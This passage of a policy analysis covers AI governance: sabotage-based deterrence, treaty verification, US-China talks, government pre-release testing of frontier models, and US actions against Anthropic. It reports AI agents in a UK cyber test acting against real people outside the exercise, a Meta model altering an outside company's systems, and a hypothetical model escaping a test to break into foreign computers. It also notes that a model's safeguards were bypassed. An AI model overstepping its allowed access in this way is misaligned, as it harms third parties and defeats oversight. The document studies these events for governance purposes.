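Barnett rates all of this as difficult to reverse, which is too broad. A country that has learned to build frontier models won't forget how, but hostility can sometimes lead to cooperation. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as a threat that pushed the United States and the Soviet Union into relatively quick agreements.

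The "almost impossible" ratings have the best support, because nobody can take back a published method or weights that thousands of people have copied. The speed of these changes is much less certain. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The number of hidden chips that an agreement can tolerate would shrink from 7,900 to 100 in four years at the slowest rate, or in thirteen months at the fastest.

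The "reversible" ratings can mislead. By Barnett's own analysis, a state that defeats chip monitoring or refuses inspections could then develop a dangerous model. Diplomats might restore the inspections a year later, but the model would still exist. Barnett also gives no timescales or costs for any reversal, so the ratings are best read as informed judgments.

He admits that there are no clear points of no return and recommends acting early. That advice would apply in any year, so it does little to help governments decide what to do first. A measurable signpost, such as an estimate that one country has several thousand untracked H100-equivalents, would be more useful. Some of his suggestions, including location tracking in new chips, are cheap enough to adopt even without one.

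### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base their strategy on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that discourages a nuclear attack. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta.

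A state that builds superintelligence endangers everyone if it loses control of the system, and could dominate everyone else if it keeps control. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project, by means ranging from a cyberattack that spoils a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the AI superpowers are already in this position. If so, deterrence requires no treaty, but it depends on four conditions.

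Deterrence by sabotage requires rivals to be able to detect a bid for dominance. Satellites can show a huge data centre, but not whether it is serving customers or training a superintelligence. They also can't detect an important new algorithm, or a decision to use existing chips for automated AI research, which might be the fastest route to dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want more transparency into data centres. That would help, but each side would have to let the other look inside, which is also one of the hardest parts of a treaty.

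Rivals must also be able to delay the project long enough to matter. Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy, and the computers of a company in a hurry are probably easy to disrupt. But if a training run saves its progress every day, crashing it delays the project by about a day plus the time for repairs. Secretly corrupting the run could waste months. Bombing the data centre might set the project back years, though the knowledge and any copies of the weights stored elsewhere would survive.

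The effects of sabotage can be temporary, as Iran's nuclear programme shows. Scher and colleagues recount that the Stuxnet cyberweapon, reportedly an American and Israeli project, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025, Israel and the United States still thought it necessary to bomb Iran's nuclear sites.

Deterrence by sabotage also depends on attribution, which means working out who carried out an attack. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, so a victim might mistake sabotage for a software bug and learn nothing about its rivals' willingness to attack. The sabotage would still delay the project, so MAIM can work without attribution as long as the attacker can keep repeating it. But it would no longer deter anyone, and the victim might retaliate against the wrong country.

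Lastly, the victim must not escalate. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires it to strike first, based on an estimate. Suppose analysts estimate a probability *p* that a rival is about to achieve dominance and a probability *q* that sabotage would start a war. If dominance and war would be equally bad, sabotage makes sense only when *p* is greater than *q*. If *q* is 10 percent and the analysts' estimates of *p* range from 5 to 40 percent, the government can't tell whether sabotage makes sense, and its rival can't tell how far it can go without being sabotaged.

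Hendrycks and colleagues propose two measures that would make war less likely: clearly communicated escalation ladders (steps that each side knows the other might take) and data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. But they also call defining escalation thresholds a "wicked" problem, one with ambiguous requirements and no purely technical fix.

The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A powerful state facing a dangerous new rival may decide that an attack is too risky, and a rival that expects this has little reason to stop. The threat of sabotage behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is most believable against a large, slow project that everyone can see.

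### From two powers to many

| Situation | Agreement to limit training | Threat of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| US-China duopoly | Workable if both accept inspections | Workable, with a risk of war |
| Five or more frontier states | More states to satisfy and inspect | More rivals to watch and more suspects after an attack |
| Secret state projects | Depends on spies and whistleblowers | Fails if nobody notices the project |
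| Dangerous model already released | Must monitor even small clusters | No single target |

Going from two frontier states to five raises the number of rivals each must watch from one to four, and the total number of such relationships from two to 20. Scher and colleagues expect a US-China coalition to win over or pressure nearly every other country. Without global enforcement, they think, a deal between the two would last only until the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. If three other states had already reached the frontier, the deal would gain no time. The council would need all five states as members, and it would have to approve inspections by majority vote so that no single state could block them.

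Having more states involved would also weaken deterrence. Each might wait for another to take the risk of attacking, and a saboteur could hope that another state would be blamed. Some of the five states might be able to attack a distant data centre only through a cyberattack.

Secret projects are a problem for both approaches. Scher and colleagues allow lighter inspections at sensitive military sites, because governments would otherwise refuse to sign, but those sites are the most likely places to hide a project. A US national project would put data centres behind military secrecy and make sabotaging an AI developer an attack on the American state. Other countries could still notice well-known researchers disappearing from their usual jobs, since only a few hundred people may be critical to frontier development.

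Once someone has published a dangerous model's weights, there is little left to sabotage. For this case, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a separate part of their strategy, which includes keeping chips away from terrorists and protecting weights from theft, though protecting weights helps only before they get out.

The treaty could still limit who runs Kimi K3. It limits unmonitored clusters to the equivalent of 16 H100s, and the limit also applies to memory, which for 16 H100s is 1.28 terabytes. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so anyone running it entirely in chip memory would need a monitored facility. A slightly smaller or more compressed model would fit under the limit. Sixteen H100s could also do all the further training the treaty allows, 10^23 operations, in six months.

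The two approaches can support each other. The treaty ultimately relies on the same threat of sabotage as MAIM, but it adds a published limit on training, inspections before any attack, and a promise not to retaliate. These would make the threat clearer and a mistaken attack less likely. The promise would not bind countries outside the treaty.

### The nuclear precedent

Scher and colleagues took many of their provisions from arms control, whose history suggests that hostile governments can accept intrusive inspections when they fear the alternative enough. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991 despite deep distrust. Hundreds of on-site inspections followed in the treaty's first few years, and the two sides also shared data from their missile tests. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with the help of over 1,400 cameras.

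Countries have limited past treaties to what they could check. The 1963 test ban allowed underground nuclear tests because the parties couldn't reliably detect them. An AI treaty on the same principle might cap training at 10^26 operations instead of 10^24, because a violator would need thousands of chips to exceed the higher limit but only 80 to exceed the lower one. The higher limit would be easier to enforce but would permit more dangerous models.

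The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea left it to do the same. Most people would still call the treaty a success. An AI treaty with that record would be a disaster by Scher and colleagues' standard, because they believe a single superintelligence could kill everyone. They accept that the precedents show such measures are feasible but don't guarantee that they would work for AI.

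Nuclear weapons are also easier to control in some ways. Nobody can copy a warhead the way they can copy model weights, and missiles have no civilian customers to object to limits on them. The resources needed to build a bomb also don't shrink severalfold every year. START I took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and in that time even a threefold annual gain in efficiency would cut the compute needed for a given AI capability almost 20,000-fold.

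### US-China talks

The U.S. and Chinese governments have only recently started talking about AI regularly. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) describes candid exchanges about AI during trade consultations in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the countries had just held their first AI dialogue, even as Trump publicly rejected such guardrails. At their summit in Washington that week, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

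The summit produced a plan for further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue". Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the American title doesn't mean the talks are about superintelligence in Scher and colleagues' sense.

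The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit overall as yielding few breakthroughs.

In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). The two sides also plan to share good practices for testing models (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)). As of November 17, the next round of talks was still due that month, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks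 Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

A communication channel between Washington and Beijing could make a crisis less dangerous. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into Chinese computers, Washington could explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an attack. The channel would do little to reveal a secret project, since a government running one has no reason to report it.

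Scher and colleagues suggest six stages for reaching their treaty and achieving its aims. The second stage includes secure communication channels, yearly confidential disclosures of data centre locations, and advance notice of large training runs. Negotiations over limits begin in the third. Washington and Beijing have announced a channel but neither of the other two measures. An exchange of data centre locations would be the clearest sign that they were preparing for limits they could verify.

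## Government testing of models before release

A government can find out what an AI model can do without a treaty, as long as the developer lets officials test it. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 largely to do this kind of testing. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. Germany has since established its own institute, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

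Testing before release lets a government ask for stronger safeguards while the developer still controls the model. It works only if developers volunteer, their home government lets them share models with allies, and someone can still delay or reverse the release. The US government interrupted this sharing for a few weeks in 2026. Developers outside the system can also release open-weight models without volunteering them for testing, and those releases may be impossible to delay or reverse.

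### What testers can see and do

The leading companies have voluntarily let the UK AI Security Institute test their models before release (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The testers examine what a model can do without safeguards, and how well its safeguards resist attempts to get around them. For the first kind of test, a company has to supply a version with the safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get.

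Neither the British nor the American institute can forbid a release. They can tell the developer what they found, warn their governments and publish the results. The developer then decides what to do, unless another part of the government steps in.

The tests can also cause harm. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people outside the exercise. The institute had given the agents internet access so they would have the tools a real attacker has. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

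### The test of GPT-6.2 Astra

From November 10 to 13, the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute had built the network with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Unlike earlier simulations, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

The model broke into the network in all 12 runs without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

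| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which is enough to show that its success was not a fluke. A model that could break into this network 78 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all twelve. But the model attacked the same network in every run, so the results are weaker evidence of how it would do against a different one.

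The conditions also favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the results don't reflect public use, because the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The test measured what someone could do with a stolen copy of a model, or after defeating its safeguards.

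OpenAI had already rated the model's cyber capability as "Critical", and the institute said its results supported that rating. This is a useful check on a company's judgment of its own product. But there is no public evidence that the test changed the release. OpenAI launched the model within days, and the institute published its findings about two weeks later.

The Zero Energy test network took five months to design, build and secure, and testing GPT-6.2 Astra took four days. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Once every new model passes a test, it can no longer show which models are more dangerous. Testers therefore have to start building the next test well before they need it and guess how capable models will be by then.

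### Executive Order 14409

The US government had no general arrangement for seeing new models early until June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order asks developers to share frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before releasing them more widely. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that it also asks developers to help choose "trusted partners", who would get early access and use it to make critical infrastructure more secure.

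*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy) describes a programme in which national security agencies have to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well or badly on it, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply it fairly.

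The order gives the government no power to block a release and expressly rules out "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy publication, argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing or new law from Congress.

An official confirmed on August 3 that the detailed framework was final but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Two days later, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models. The exemption is well sourced, but the administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, so nobody outside the process could check the exemption's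 wording.

### Voluntary testing with a threat behind it

Adam Conner, head of technology policy at the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the programme works as a licensing system in practice. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's most capable models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model widely only after the administration reportedly approved it in early July.

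In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the government's request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Conner (2026) returned to the argument in October in *The Many Open Questions*, noting that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

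Other observers had reached the same view by the end of June, including the Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026) and Lee in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). The argument is persuasive about the government's power over the leading companies but less conclusive about the framework itself, because both episodes came before August and neither involved a company that had simply refused to share a model. It is still unknown what penalty, if any, a company would face for refusing.

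If Conner is right, testing now depends less on developers volunteering and more on the judgment of whoever runs the programme. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained in June that the government had hired none of the necessary experts and had an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models, according to PYMNTS. A formal licensing law would normally give developers published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, none of which they can count on under informal pressure.

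### Who was allowed to test Mythos 5.1

On September 1, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without first giving it to the British institute. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The British government said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

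Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. Its launch announcement said only that the model was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to expand access. British officials suspected a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The report came two days after the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

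| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The British institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | Established, as the institute's head acknowledged it |
| The White House asked companies to wait for US tests | Well supported, as American and British officials described it |
| That request caused Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 | Likely but unconfirmed |
| The White House withdrew the request in October | Reported by The Telegraph, and consistent with later events |

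OpenAI's decision to share GPT-6 Astra is the main reason to doubt that the White House caused Anthropic's decision. If the policy covered every frontier model, either US testers had already finished testing Astra or officials were applying the policy unevenly. The British institute's riskiest cyber tests were also on hold in early September, but nobody has cited the hold as Anthropic's reason, and the institute still tested Astra.

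According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, The Telegraph reported in October that the White House had reversed its request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). A month later the institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, so at least OpenAI was sharing models again.

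A request from one White House office was apparently enough to interrupt the testing, without the US government having to take control of either company, and another White House decision ended the interruption. Britain could make its access more secure by negotiating a written agreement with the United States that sets a maximum delay, such as ten days after American testing begins. Without one, Britain's best-funded safety programme can lose access to the models it most needs to see whenever relations between the two governments deteriorate.

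### An open-weight model from outside the system

If a Chinese start-up that had no agreement with either institute published the weights of a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, testers would probably get the model on the same day as everyone else. The American framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, even from American developers. If testers needed four days to discover how dangerous the model was, thousands of people could have downloaded it by then.

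The developer of a closed model could still withdraw it after a bad test result, as Anthropic did in June, but the start-up couldn't recall the weights it had released. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that governments can act at certain chokepoints even after the developer has lost control of a model.

Theft of a model would be nearly as hard to reverse as its publication. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, told The Guardian in October that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. A model could go through every stage of voluntary testing and still end up with someone who never agreed to any conditions.

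With open weights, testers can examine a model without anyone's permission and remove its safeguards themselves instead of asking the developer for a special version. An institute can therefore keep testing such models even if every developer stops cooperating. But it loses the chance to act before a model is public, which is the main reason for pre-release testing.

The exemption also treats similar models differently. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would exempt it from review under the framework as reported.

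### Whether testing should be mandatory

Voluntary testing works worst on the developers that most need it, because a careless company can decline. A legal requirement would cover careful and careless companies alike and give neither an advantage. It could also replace private pressure from the White House with public rules that a court can review. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with disclosure and judicial review.

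The US government has so far preferred to rely on promises from AI companies. In September, six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In October, the administration's AI task force went a little further and said that developers must report security incidents. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants the government to be able to investigate serious incidents too. Reporting and investigation would help officials learn from failures, but neither would require models to be tested before release.

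Opponents of mandatory testing have a good argument that a government with the power to hold back a model can also use that power to favour a friendly company or demand political changes to what the model says. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access before an election. Court review and published criteria would reduce this danger, though a model might be obsolete before a court reaches a decision.

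Kimi K3 trailed the best American models by about five months, so a 30-day wait before release that applied only to American developers would use up about a fifth of that lead. The wait would do less damage if the developers used the time for safety work they had to do anyway.

Testers could also run out of capacity. If twenty developers each released four frontier models a year, a team that ran one four-day test at a time would spend 320 days a year testing for hacking ability alone. It could run tests in parallel, but it would still have to build new ones and interpret the results. Mandatory testing is much more practical with three or four developers, and if a law were written for that number, testers would need a larger budget as other developers caught up.

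Many critics doubt that testing an open-weight model achieves anything, because users can strip out its safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can sometimes defeat a closed model's safeguards too, but a company can watch for such attempts on its own servers and close the user's account. A better reply is that testers can examine the open-weight model with its safeguards removed. If that version is dangerous, they should treat the model as dangerous, whatever safeguards the developer has added.

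MacCarthy also thinks the government could enforce a ban by ordering websites and cloud companies not to host models that fail the tests. This would keep most businesses from using these models. It would be less effective against a criminal group that has its own chips and a copy from abroad, which is why MacCarthy wants China to cooperate.

On balance, the case for a mandatory test is strongest for open-weight models near the frontier, because nobody can correct a mistake after release. The reported American framework does the opposite. Congress could start by requiring a test for dangerous capabilities before any developer under US jurisdiction publishes the weights of such a model, with a fixed deadline so that officials can't block a release by doing nothing.

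### What testing achieves after release

Even when testers can't stop a model, they can warn the people it might be used against. On the day the institute published the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their cyber risk. It advised them to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. These steps help against any capable attacker, including one using a model that no institute has tested.

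Tests of the leading closed models also give early warning of what open models may soon be able to do. Chinese models, many of them open-weight, usually trail the leading models by four to fourteen months in general capability. If the same lag holds for hacking, one could match GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 hacking performance between January and November 2027, or around April at the average lag. This estimate is rough because the lag in hacking may differ, but it gives network owners a date to plan for.

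The warning is useful only if testers have access to the leading models and publish what they find. Officials might learn as much from a classified American benchmark as they did from Zero Energy, but a hospital deciding how quickly to replace its old servers would learn nothing. The institutes could publish a short summary of each dangerous capability as soon as a model demonstrates it, leaving out details that would help an attacker. They could then run the same tests on every major open-weight model the day it is released, and tell network owners whether the estimated date still holds.

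## Government control of the leading developers

A government that controls an AI developer can make the final decision about a model, which voluntary testing leaves to the developer. Some people favour government control as a safety strategy because a state could end the race between its own companies and guard model weights as closely as it guards weapons. But government control would also disrupt other strategies, including outside audits, published safety frameworks and the limits companies place on how customers use their models.

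The United States doesn't own any leading AI developer. But in 2026 it blacklisted Anthropic for refusing a contract term, forced two of the company's models off the market, and reportedly discussed taking a stake in OpenAI.

### From contracts to ownership

| Form of control | What the government gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Influence over products it buys | The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million |
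| Directive | Power over who may use a model | The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models |
| Equity stake | A share of profits, and perhaps votes | Reported talks on 5 percent of OpenAI |
| Control of management | Power to choose directors and executives | The 2008 takeover of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
| State-run project | Ownership, staff and secrecy | The Manhattan Project |

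In 2024, some AI governance researchers predicted that the US government would combine several forms of soft nationalization and take full ownership only as a last resort. Private investors had put more than $1 trillion into the industry, and companies such as Google had built their AI work into the rest of their business, so a takeover would be expensive and would face lawsuits. American officials also tend to believe that competition keeps the country ahead, and they could probably achieve most of their national security goals without owning the companies.

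This prediction has held up so far. The US government has used contracts, procurement law and export controls, but it has not bought a company. In December, the National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

Government control has risen and fallen within weeks, whereas the same researchers expected it to grow step by step as officials became more worried about security. A judge blocked the first orders against Anthropic after 27 days, the Commerce Department dropped its export controls on the company's models in June or early July, and the White House reversed its request to delay British testing. The researchers also thought the US wouldn't slow its own frontier AI without an international agreement, but the June controls briefly withdrew two of the best American models without one. A safety plan therefore needs to account for sudden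 orders that may not last, as well as a gradual takeover.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and thought existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the negotiations in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

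On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon and its partners from working with it. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The two threats conflicted, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the other that national defence required it.

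Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The following morning, one of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

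Hegseth had relied on two laws, which send legal challenges to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue twice. In San Francisco, Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26 while she considered the case. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the designation under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage military supplies during an active conflict.

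On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had done so without first giving the company a fair hearing. A week later, Michael replied that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026)). The second designation was still in force because Lin's judgment did not cover it. On September 25, the appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

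| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |
| Position in late November | Struck down, along with the wider bans | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

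The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its supply chain, but contractors may do unrelated business with Anthropic, and the civilian agencies that Lin's judgment covers can't enforce Trump's ban. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

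### A company's right to refuse a use

The appeals court's reasoning matters to every developer that trains its models to decline some requests. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that a company can "manipulate" its product under the 2018 law without a bad motive. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had pointed out that it can't switch off a model once the Pentagon is running it. The judges answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

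That answer is correct, but it applies equally to Anthropic's competitors. Every developer shapes its models through training, and according to Lin's order, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before approving it. Anthropic differed from the companies that might replace it mainly because it had openly refused a contract term.

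In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that the company replacing Anthropic would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or be designated a security threat. She would have limited the law to deliberate subversion and deception.

The Pentagon has a legitimate worry, since a model that refuses a task during a battle could get soldiers killed. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes, and Anthropic had offered to help it move to another. But being officially labeled a security threat harms a company much more than losing a customer. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, and the company estimated that those actions together would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the most its Pentagon agreement could have paid.

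Even before the dispute, Anthropic had little power to enforce its restrictions, because they existed only in the contract and the company couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. A safety strategy that relies on companies refusing dangerous military uses therefore depends on the government honoring its contracts and on courts protecting companies from retaliation.

### The June export controls

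On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it would need a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. An official told Axios that the reason was another company's claim to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. The administration had already asked Anthropic to pause the release, but it had not done so. The administration wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*).

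Anthropic cut off all its customers that night, including Americans, saying it had to do so to comply. A developer can't quickly check the nationality of everyone who uses its model, especially when they reach it through another company's product. The controls also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Under American export law, a foreign person is generally anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, so some of the people who built and tested the models would have needed a licence to keep working on them.

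The government lifted the controls within three weeks. When it imposed them, Anthropic was already on the Pentagon's blacklist. According to Axios, the company was now considered too dangerous for either the government or foreigners to use. Other parts of the government disagreed about government use, since the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using an earlier Mythos model in April.

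The episode is encouraging for anyone who wants governments to be able to stop a dangerous model. One letter took two frontier models off the market worldwide in an evening, without a takeover or a new law, though this would not have worked on models with open weights.

The US government's decision-making was much less encouraging. It began with a claim by a single company. The government had published no standard for imposing or lifting the controls, and no court reviewed them before they took effect. The controls also applied to foreign governments, so Britain's AI Security Institute would have needed a licence to check whether Mythos was as dangerous as the US government feared.

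### A possible stake and a task force

OpenAI and the administration have reportedly discussed a 5 percent government stake in the company. A shareholder of that size can't normally control a company, so the stake would be a mild form of nationalization unless it came with a board seat or a veto. In 2025, the government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel without getting either.

A government stake in an AI developer would give the public a share of the profits, but it could distort the government's decisions about safety. If a new model added $100 billion to OpenAI's value, a 5 percent stake would gain $5 billion. Officials deciding whether to hold the model back would have a reason to allow its release and to be harder on OpenAI's competitors. This conflict of interest would be smaller if the government held shares in every leading developer, although it would still profit from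 faster releases.

In October, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. An intelligence chief has secret information about foreign projects and staff with security clearances, which would both help in judging dangerous models. But intelligence agencies rarely publish the reasons for their decisions, so companies that have to satisfy the task force may find it as hard to predict as the Commerce Department was in June.

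### Safety work inside a state project

Full nationalization would change safety work much more than any of these measures. It would probably affect foreign researchers first. The June controls excluded them for a few weeks, but a classified project would exclude anyone without a security clearance for as long as it lasted. Clearances are slow even for willing applicants. Anthropic waited 18 months for the one that allows its facilities to support top-secret work. A safety team that lost a third of its members on the day of a takeover might not replace them before the project finished its next model.

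Published safety frameworks would lose most of their force. SB 53 generally wouldn't apply to the project, and outsiders couldn't check whether anyone was following a framework they couldn't read. The project could still keep thresholds and required safeguards as internal rules, as nuclear weapons programmes do, but its managers could change those rules without any customer, investor or journalist finding out.

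Whistleblowing would become riskier. An employee who tells a newspaper about a failed safety test may lose their job at a private company, but may go to prison if the project is classified. They could legally tell an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee instead, but this works only if those officials are independent and understand the problem. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, so neither condition can be taken for granted.

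Outside audits could continue if the auditors had security clearances, and might even improve. METR's published assessment of Anthropic omitted most of the best evidence, whereas auditors in a state project could describe such evidence in full to a small group of cleared officials. But the project would choose its auditors and decide who read their reports, and the wider research community would lose the chance to spot mistakes.

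Government control would probably make model weights more secure. A government can vet staff, isolate computers from the internet and use intelligence about who is trying to break in. Private companies' current defences would not stop a hostile state, according to Geoffrey Irving, the former British institute scientist. Still, military guards and strict secrecy did not stop the physicist Klaus Fuchs from passing the Manhattan Project's bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

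### The case for a national project

Supporters argue that a national project would end the race between American companies. A single national developer could use four months of the average seven-month lead over China for safety work and still be ahead.

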